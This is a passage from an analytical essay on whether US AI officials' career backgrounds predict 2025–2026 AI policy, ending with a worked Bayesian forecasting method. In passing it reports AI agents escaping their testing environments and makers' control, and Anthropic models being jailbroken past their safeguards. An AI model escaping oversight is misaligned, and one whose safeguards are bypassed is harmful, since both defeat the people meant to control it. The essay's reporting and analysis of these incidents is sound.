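| Scott Kupor, task force vice chair | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Looser rules | Since October 2026 (personnel director since July 2025) | Too early to judge |

The table omits at least two people who worked on AI in Biden's White House. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, chaired its AI council, and Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar, was its special adviser on AI. Without them, Kelly is the only official in the table appointed by Biden's administration.

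The table also omits whoever ran the testing center day to day between Kelly's departure and April 2026. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of American coverage, describes Sacks as in charge of the center. That seems to be a mistake, since Sacks's post was in the White House and the center belongs to the Commerce Department.

Most of the predictions were reconstructed after the outcomes were known, so a match between the third column and the last proves little. The prediction about Sacks is an exception. When Trump named him in December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the post would probably help bring about the crypto deregulation Trump had promised during the campaign.

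### Deregulation in 2025

Trump's plans for AI were also public before he chose anyone to carry them out. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump named Sacks five months later. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed an order, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, telling his science adviser, Sacks and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The policy was therefore in place before the Senate confirmed Kratsios.

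Policy moved in the same direction for the rest of the year. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists a July plan to find and remove "onerous regulations" and a December order aimed at state AI laws. Sacks's career in venture capital would have correctly predicted this direction, but anyone who had read the platform already expected looser federal policy and could have learned nothing more about the direction from his career.

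It might have helped them predict some of the details. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government, says Sacks "orchestrated" giveaways to the AI and crypto industries. The December order is probably the best evidence that Sacks himself influenced policy. The platform had not mentioned state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a measure to block them. Axios reports that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser from Silicon Valley, kept pushing for federal law to override them. A president who wanted light regulation but had no adviser from the technology industry might have left state AI laws alone.

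Kratsios had a record from a similar job as US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, when he promoted principles directing federal agencies to avoid holding AI back with unnecessary rules. That record and his later job at Scale AI pointed in the same direction, so we can't tell from his case which was the better predictor.

At the testing center, the change of leader came after the change of policy. The Commerce Department had set up the center in November 2023, at Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. Kelly announced her departure about two weeks after Trump took office. The head of the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had already left, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither organization had a permanent leader. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell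 reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

Kelly joined Anthropic soon after leaving. Nobody could have used that job to predict what she did during her year in charge, but knowing about it now makes it tempting to reinterpret her testing agreement with the company.

### Tighter controls in June 2026

Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026, according to Reuters. The official reason was that he had used up the 130 non-consecutive days that a special government employee may serve (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He went on to co-chair the president's science and technology council with Kratsios.

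Policy tightened within about ten weeks. On 2 June Trump signed an order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The text in the Federal Register (2026) still contains the phrase "working collaboratively with the private sector". It also says the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models, as Eastern Mirror reports. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called parts of the order a "rehash" of Biden's.

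Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed something close to licensing on one company. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that people could "jailbreak" Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, using prompts that bypass their safeguards. The next night the department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to the models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone.

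According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had first threatened controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. By the end of June the controls were gone, and Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans.

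Lutnick's record is good evidence against explaining this turn by officials' backgrounds. He ran the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald before joining the government. In June 2025 he was promising to free innovators from standards, and in June 2026 he signed the letter imposing the controls. His earlier career was the same on both dates, so it cannot explain the difference.

Sacks's departure is harder to rule out as a cause. With him gone and Krishnan about to leave, two of the strongest advocates of deregulation had less say in daily decisions. But the technology changed within a few weeks of his departure, so we can't separate the effects of the two events. By late April, Anthropic was letting only about 40 organisations use an early version of Mythos because it was potentially so good at hacking.

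Sacks also kept some influence. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision to block the models as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Sacks, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, kept pressing for the industry-friendly positions that Sacks favoured. The controls therefore came in while people who shared Sacks's outlook were still arguing for it.

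Sacks is the only person on that list who appears in the table. Fall, who ran the testing center, was reportedly briefed on the models' abilities, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline. Their results apparently had little effect on the decision, so Fall's CV would not have helped an observer forecast how the government would treat dangerous models.

Personal connections may have affected whom officials listened to. Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but Jassy called him, and a source told Axios that private companies trust him. He and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Bessent's hedge fund background could explain this, though chief executives call treasury secretaries whatever job the secretary held before.

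Axios' sources also blame bad relations between Anthropic and the administration, which officials' employment histories would not show. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes an administration torn between its dislike of regulation and its recognition that advanced models threaten national security. On that account, a forecaster needed to know which concern would guide policy in a given week, and Amazon's phone call was probably more useful for that than any official's background.

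### Why Burns lasted only days

The Commerce Department dropped Burns in April 2026. He may already have been past onboarding, since Transformer reports that the White House intervened four days into his tenure. Сизов cites a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources said officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

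Burns's career suggested that he would push for tougher tests of AI systems. At OpenAI he had led a study of whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones, a central problem in keeping advanced AI under control. But he never got to make policy, so we can't check that prediction.

His affiliation better predicted whether he would keep the job. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the dispute over how the Pentagon could use the company's models. Someone who knew about the dispute could have predicted trouble for a director who had just come from Anthropic, without knowing his views on testing.

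Burns's particular employer seems to have mattered more than his profession. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. Burns's tie to one firm seems to have predicted how the White House treated him, whereas the studies of audit firms and drug companies found that such ties predicted how officials treated the firm.

One removal isn't much evidence, especially at an agency where directors leave so quickly. Kelly stayed about a year, and Fall stayed three months despite a far safer background that included a senior post in Trump's first administration. It would have been reasonable to forecast that Burns would leave within a year even if he had never worked at Anthropic. His work there mainly helps explain why he left within days.

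Removals like this can also create a false link between background and policy in studies of the officials who stayed, just as selective appointments can. If a president removes people whose backgrounds suggest policies he dislikes, those who stay long enough to have a record will mostly have backgrounds that suit him.

Burns probably would not have changed much if he had stayed. He had just left Anthropic, so he would probably have had to recuse himself from the dispute over Mythos and Fable. He also could not have forced anyone to act on CAISI's results, because AI companies and other agencies have no legal duty to follow its advice.

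### The testing center under Fall and Raman

Fall came from research management. He held posts at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the Energy Department, where he directed the Office of Science (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He then spent three years at MITRE, which runs research centers for the government, and became an adviser at the Commerce Department.

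A forecaster might have expected Fall to continue the tests and keep publishing the results. The tests continued, but in May the department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's new order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

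The pause was not simply a favour to industry. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a release from Republican Senator Ted Budd's office, includes his letter asking the White House to let the center publish again. Budd argued that the center's reports helped American developers and had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

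Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, though in April the department had introduced him as "the next Director" and said he would bring scientific leadership. Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but had not done so by early November.

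Academics usually want to publish their results, so Raman's years at Purdue might have suggested that the reports would return, but they had not by early November. The center's openness did not visibly change when a university engineer replaced a government research manager as director, which suggests that the director no longer controls what the center publishes.

The center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press, according to ABC News. Critics fear that officials will soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. The request gives forecasters another reason to consider the White House before the next director's background.

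Congress could give the director more power. A draft bill that Transformer describes would authorise $100 million for the center and let it license the organisations that audit AI models. A more modest bill would write the center's existing role into law. If either passed, the director's background would matter more than it does now.

### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump gathered AI executives at the White House to announce a voluntary safety accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the one-page document, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. It has no penalties or timeline. Trump also ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).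 This is presumably why CAISI became CAISSI.

No recent appointment of an AI official could explain the accord. It followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and Vice President JD Vance said at the event that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The incidents probably explain why the White House acted in September, and that preference explains why it asked companies for promises instead of imposing rules.

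Trump named the task force's leaders five days later. Clayton chairs it, with Ferguson, Michael and Kupor as vice chairs. Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) also lists Hegseth as a member, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside advisers. The group has no budget or legal powers of its own, but it must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

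In a CNBC interview published on 30 September, just before Trump chose him, Clayton rejected a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive had proposed that month. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said. That interview is therefore a better predictor of his opposition to a slowdown than his decades in corporate law. His opposition also fits Trump's stated aims, so it may have helped him get the job.

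Even an official's published views can be a poor guide when circumstances change, as Ferguson's record shows. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. He argued that the agency should not treat a tool as illegal just because someone might misuse it. In December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr. This fits his dissent, but also Trump's July 2025 plan, which required the FTC to review earlier AI cases.

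By October 2026 Ferguson was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. Stan reports that the companies could expect formal demands within weeks. Few readers of the dissent would have predicted this investigation, although it does not strictly contradict the dissent, because an agent that escapes on its own is a different problem from a tool that people misuse. Ferguson's career had not changed since 2024, but AI agents had started causing incidents.

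Whether Michael's background predicted what happened depends on how we define the outcome. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic counts against the prediction that his years at Uber would make him sympathetic to technology companies. It fits fairly well with the prediction that they would make him eager to put new products to use quickly, because the Pentagon was demanding fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's models. But Hegseth, Michael's superior, made the declaration against the company.

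Kupor's old firm invests heavily in AI and has opposed many proposals to regulate it, so the simplest forecast is that he would oppose regulation too. But the federal personnel office, which he runs, does not regulate AI companies. His background may affect what he says in task force meetings, though outsiders will have trouble telling whether it did.

### Testing bodies in Britain and the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute has been steadier than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI in 2023, under a Conservative government, and stayed after Labour won the 2024 election. She also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. Leung gained influence in London after working for a leading AI company, while Burns apparently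 lost his job in Washington because of a similar background. The main difference may be that the British government had no dispute with Leung's former employer.

The British institute also has far more money than the American center, CAISI. ABC News reports that its budget is eight times as large, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ because Transformer adds half of a two-year federal loan to CAISI's $10 million, for a total of about $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

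OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found. This could be because the British institute has a larger budget and staff, or because the United States keeps the center's findings secret.

Lucilla Sioli, a career official at the European Commission, became the first head of the EU's AI Office in 2024. Unlike the British and American bodies, the office enforces binding rules, so its head may have more influence over companies. But the AI Act fixes many of the duties that companies face, and a career in the Commission is weak evidence of how strictly someone will enforce them.

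### How little ten officials can show

Because there are so few AI officials to study, research on industry influence over AI policy has relied more on expert opinion. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the industry instead of the public.

Fifteen of the experts mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda and 13 mentioned advocacy. The revolving door was not among the six channels they raised most often. These opinions about how influence works don't measure what officials did, but they do suggest that a company can affect policy without a former employee in office, as Amazon seems to have done in June.

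The table provides very few fair tests of background. Burns made no policy, Fall and Raman had little control over the decisions that mattered most, and the task force is two months old. That leaves Kelly, Sacks and Kratsios. Even if we count all three predictions as correct, they would all come true one time in eight by luck alone, if each had an even chance:

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

Bringing the odds of pure luck below 5% would take five correct predictions in a row, and the predictions would have to be independent. These are not, because Sacks and Kratsios worked on the same policies for the same president, which makes them closer to one case than two. Kelly came from government and served under Biden, while Sacks and Kratsios came most recently from the technology industry and served under Trump. No analysis of these three people can therefore separate the effect of their careers from the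 effect of the presidents they worked for.

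## Turning a background into a probability

A forecaster has to use a number from another field to decide how much an official's background should change a forecast about AI policy. Central banking is a good candidate because Wirsching reports both how much more governors from finance deregulated and how much deregulation varied from year to year. The resulting number is small, and it belongs at the end of the calculation.

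### Leave the career until last

The forecaster should start from the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in comparable cases. The forecaster should then adjust for the appointer's stated aims and the post's mandate (its duties and powers), and only after that for the official's career.

The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

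posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For a career, the likelihood ratio is

P / P

where K is everything the forecaster has already taken into account. If every ratio respects K, the order of the steps makes no difference to the answer. In practice it helps to leave the career until last, because it is easy to forget that the appointer's aims may already explain most of what the career seems to predict.

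The earlier example of 100 presidents shows the error that comes from leaving out K. Industry veterans ran 36 of the 50 agencies that deregulated and 24 of the 50 that did not, so the ratio for a veteran appears to be 0.72 / 0.48 = 1.5. A forecaster who knows that the president wants deregulation should start at 80%, or odds of 4. Multiplying by 1.5 raises the odds to 6, or 86%, but this counts the president's aims twice. When the president wanted deregulation, veterans ran 80% of the agencies that deregulated and 80% of those that did not, so the correct ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 80%.

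### A ratio from central banking

Wirsching's estimate of 0.013 more deregulation a year under governors from finance equals about 0.26 standard deviations of yearly reform (0.013 / 0.05).

To turn this into a probability, imagine two normal curves of the same width, one for governors from finance and one for everyone else, with their centres 0.26 standard deviations apart. The midpoint between them is a change of about 0.022 a year, and each centre is 0.13 standard deviations away from it. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x, then

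P(above the midpoint | finance) = Φ(0.13) = 55%

P(above the midpoint | other) = Φ(−0.13) = 45%

If the two kinds of governor are equally common, those from finance account for 55% of the years above the midpoint and 45% of the years below it. The likelihood ratio is 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2. Learning that the governor came from finance would raise the probability of faster-than-midpoint deregulation from 50% to 55%.

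The ratio depends on how common the background is. Governors from finance were in office in a third of the years in Wirsching's data, which raises the ratio to about 1.3 because the base rate then mostly reflects governors from other backgrounds. About 69% of the American agency heads in Duchin and Wang's study had worked in the private sector. If the gap between officials with and without the background were the same, a background that common would have a ratio of only 1.14.

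The ratio of 1.2 is very uncertain. The confidence interval around Wirsching's estimate corresponds to ratios from 1 to about 1.55. The normal curve is also a crude fit. The largest yearly change in the data was 0.333, more than six standard deviations above the average, which a normal curve would almost never produce in 840 observations. If a few very large reforms under former financiers account for much of the effect, the ratio for an ordinary year is closer to 1.

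A longer forecast could justify a larger ratio. If the effect were steady, it would grow in proportion to time, while random variation would grow only with the square root of time, so the ratio would reach about 1.7 over a governor's average term of 6.2 years. But Wirsching's estimates shrink for reforms one to five years later, so the effect may not be steady. Most forecasts about AI officials also cover a year or two at most.

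### Why the ratio should usually be smaller

Leaders may appoint someone from finance because they already want deregulation, and a forecaster who follows the news will know more about a government's plans than Wirsching's controls capture. The ratio falls to 1.1 if half of the 0.013 reflects aims the forecaster already knows, and to 1 if all of it does, in which case the appointee's career adds nothing to the forecast.

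An unexpected appointment can be informative, although mostly about the government that makes it. Wirsching notes that left-wing governments may choose conservative policymakers to reassure financial markets. Someone who expected such a government to tighten banking rules would learn something about it when it appointed a banker.

The ratio could also point the other way. Duchin and Wang found more enforcement under agency heads who came from the private sector and later returned to it. If that pattern holds for AI, an industry background should make a forecaster expect stricter enforcement, with a ratio for looser policy of perhaps 1/1.2. Someone who thinks the two directions equally likely, and the effects equally large, should use a ratio of 1. Someone who is 70% confident that industry veterans are looser should use about 1.08:

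(0.7 × 0.545 + 0.3 × 0.455) / (0.7 × 0.455 + 0.3 × 0.545) = 1.08

Here 0.545 and 0.455 are the two shares that produce a ratio of exactly 1.2.

### Will the task force recommend binding rules?

Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that Trump's AI task force has 120 days to report, starting from 15 October 2026, when it adopted its charter. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. It did not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

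A forecaster could ask whether the task force will recommend binding requirements on AI developers. The word "binding" needs a definition, because Trump has called September's voluntary accord "morally binding", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A usable version of the question would be:

Will the task force publish a report by 31 March 2027 that recommends at least one new legal duty, enforceable by penalties, for companies that develop AI models?

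Mandatory incident reporting would count, but a plea for companies to honour the accord or a recommendation to enforce existing law would not. The answer would be no if the report stayed secret or came out after March. The task force has commissioned a separate study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, and recommendations that appear only there would not count.

Audits are the hardest case. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Scott Kupor and other officials think outside audits and direct reports to company boards could have legal consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional oversight. A recommendation that companies adopt audits voluntarily should still resolve as no, even if a company that misled investors about the results could end up in court.

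Nobody seems to have counted how often government task forces on new technologies recommend new legal duties. Suppose the figure is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. This is a judgment, as is every number in the next two steps.

The appointer's aims lower the odds a lot. The White House has said it prefers cooperation with AI companies to regulation. Kupor told Curi that under Trump's instructions innovation cannot be "bottlenecked", and argued against a regulatory scheme based on "a static set of knowledge". If statements like these are four times as likely when no binding recommendation is coming, the odds fall to 1 to 6, or a probability of 14%.

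The task force's actions since then raise the odds a little. In October its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and Emil Michael is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A legal duty to use that system would be a natural next step. The task force also reports partly to Susie Wiles, who, according to Curi, has worked behind the scenes for some oversight. But Stan reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. A combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 brings the odds to 1 to 4, or 20%.

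Only now does the career come in. Under the default coding rule, Jay Clayton has no known tie to an AI developer, so the forecast stays at 20%. Someone who codes his decades in corporate law as an industry tie would divide the odds by 1.2:

0.25 / 1.2 = 0.208, or about 17%

The 1.2 came from a cut-off halfway between two groups, but a binding recommendation is less likely. Moving the cut-off so that only 20% of cases count as strict gives almost the same answer, about 17%.

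This still assumes that Clayton decides what the report recommends. He has to reconcile officials who disagree, and the recommendations go to a president who has made his wishes clear. If there is a 50% chance that Clayton controls the outcome, the forecast is halfway between the two figures:

0.5 × 17.2% + 0.5 × 20% = 18.6%

The table shows the forecast under other assumptions about what an industry tie means. It leaves out the adjustment for control, which would halve every change from 20%.

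| Assumption about an industry tie | Ratio for looser policy | Chance of a binding recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Top of Wirsching's confidence interval | 1.55 | 14% |
| Wirsching's estimate, one official in three has the tie | 1.32 | 16% |
| Rounded ratio, half of officials have the tie | 1.2 | 17% |
| Half the effect reflects aims already known | 1.11 | 18% |
| All of it does | 1 | 20% |
| Industry veterans are stricter | 1/1.2 | 23% |

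Kupor's years in venture capital are a clearer tie to AI than anything in Clayton's career. But the forecast already includes what Kupor told Curi about regulation, and knowing an official's former employer adds little once a forecaster has used the official's own statement on the question.

### How much accuracy the career buys

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

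q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nobody can avoid it. The second part is the penalty for giving the wrong probability.

Suppose the true probability for the task force is 17.2%. A forecaster who ignored Clayton's career and said 20% would add 0.028², or about 0.0008, to an unavoidable expected squared error of 0.143. If Clayton has only a 50% chance of controlling the outcome, ignoring his career adds about 0.0002. Using an official's career helps most when the forecast starts near 50%, but even then a likelihood ratio of 1.2 reduces the expected error by only 0.002.

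Someone who kept the 40% base rate when the right answer was 20% would incur a penalty of 0.04, about 50 times the penalty for ignoring the career. That multiple depends on invented ratios, but the appointer's aims and the mandate would have to be very weak evidence for the career to matter more.

A gain this small is also nearly impossible to confirm. A forecaster would need around 2,900 independent forecasts of the same kind for the expected improvement from shifting the forecast from 20% to 17.2% to stand out from chance at the usual 5% threshold. If the shift were half as large, it would take about 12,000.

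### Which signals to look at first

No study has compared all the evidence available on the day of an appointment, so the following order is partly a judgment.

| Signal | Reason for its place | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and legal powers | They determine which outcomes are possible. US law requires evidence that drugs work, whoever runs the FDA, while the AI testing center cannot make companies act on its results. | Clear from the law, but its rank is a judgment |
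| Appointer's stated aims | The 2024 Republican platform predicted the AI deregulation of 2025 before Trump named anyone to carry it out. | Several cases, with Kevin Warsh's Fed as an exception |
| Reporting line | Officials paused the testing center's public reports under one director, and the reports had not resumed under a very different one by early November. | One or two cases |
| Official's published views | Paul Atkins at the SEC and Vinay Prasad at the FDA largely acted on positions they had already taken. | Hand-picked cases, with Andrew Ferguson as a partial exception |
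| Past employers | Large studies find associations, but in different directions. | Best measured, usually weak for broad policy |
| Budget | It limits how much an agency can do, with little bearing on how strict it wants to be. | Judgment |

The order should change with the post. The reporting line could come first when nobody knows who is really in charge, because it shows whose aims the forecaster should use. For example, the White House now wants informal reports from the testing center's staff, so a forecaster who looked only at the commerce secretary's statements could easily miss a change of plan. For a central bank governor whom the president cannot easily remove, published views should probably rank above the appointer's aims. On a commission that splits along party lines, party should rank above both.

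Budget would rank higher if the question were how many models the testing center will test. On its current budget, the center may be unable to test many more even if its next director wants to.

Past employers rank low partly because they are a poor way to distinguish the two camps Curi describes inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, has encouraged some oversight of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, is wary of new regulation. Coding by background would group both as "investor", so a forecaster would do better to read what each has said about AI.

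If the question is how an official will treat one particular company, however, a recent tie to that company should move up the list, unless the official has to step aside from the decision.

### Common errors

These mistakes are easy to make and most of them leave visible symptoms.

1. Counting party twice. The forecaster adjusts for a Republican president, then for a Republican nominee, then for the nominee's career in corporate law, as if these were unrelated facts. If each has a ratio of 1.5 on its own, multiplying all three takes a 50% forecast to 77%. If they all reflect the same thing, the right answer is 60%. The symptom is a string of adjustments that all point the same way and would all have been different under another president.

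2. Choosing the affiliation after the fact. The symptom is a label with no date on it, or a rule that picks the longest job for one official and the latest job for another.

3. Ignoring turnover. If an official has a 50% chance of still being in the job when the decision comes, and then a 50% chance of controlling it, only a quarter of the adjustment for background should remain. The 20% forecast would move to 19.3%, not 17%. The symptom is a forecast for next year that gives no probability that the official will still be there.

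4. Treating colleagues as independent evidence. Kupor and Michael both came from the technology industry, and the same president chose both for the same task force. Applying the ratio once for each of them counts his preferences twice. The symptom is a forecast that becomes more extreme with every name on the list.

5. Using a headline figure as a likelihood ratio. Turning Mishra and Reshef's "three times more deregulation" into a ratio of 3, for instance, would cut the task force forecast from 20% to 8%. A CV that moves a forecast by more than ten points is usually a sign that something like this has happened.

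6. Looking only at cases where the outcome occurred. "Most officials who deregulated came from industry" may be true just because most officials came from industry. The symptom is that nobody mentions how many of the officials who did not deregulate came from there too.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

A forecaster can test whether officials' backgrounds improve predictions by writing down three probabilities for each question before the outcome is known. The first uses only the base rate, the second adds the appointer's aims and the mandate, and the third adds the official's career. Career information has helped if the third set has a lower average Brier score than the second. Comparing the third set with the first would also count any improvement that came from the appointer's aims and the mandate.

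One result would be weak evidence about whether Clayton's background had any effect, because either result could easily happen whether or not it did. If the task force recommends no binding rules, the 17% forecast scores 0.030 and the 20% forecast 0.040, so taking the career into account seems to have improved the forecast. If it does recommend them, the scores are 0.685 and 0.640, and taking the career into account seems to have made the forecast worse.

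The set should include officials whose backgrounds predict stricter policy and those whose backgrounds predict looser policy. It should also keep officials who left early.

Calibration is worth checking separately. Of 50 independent forecasts of 20%, about ten should come true, although anything from five to 15 would not be surprising. If half of a forecaster's 20% forecasts come true, the forecaster has a bigger problem than how careers were coded, and probably used the wrong base rate or misread the appointer's aims.

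Forecasts about the same administration are rarely independent. Ten questions about Clayton's task force could all depend on one decision by Trump, and counting them as ten separate successes would exaggerate the evidence. A simple remedy is to average each official's scores, then average those results under each president, and compare the presidents. With only Biden and Trump to compare so far, the answer for AI will remain very uncertain for years.
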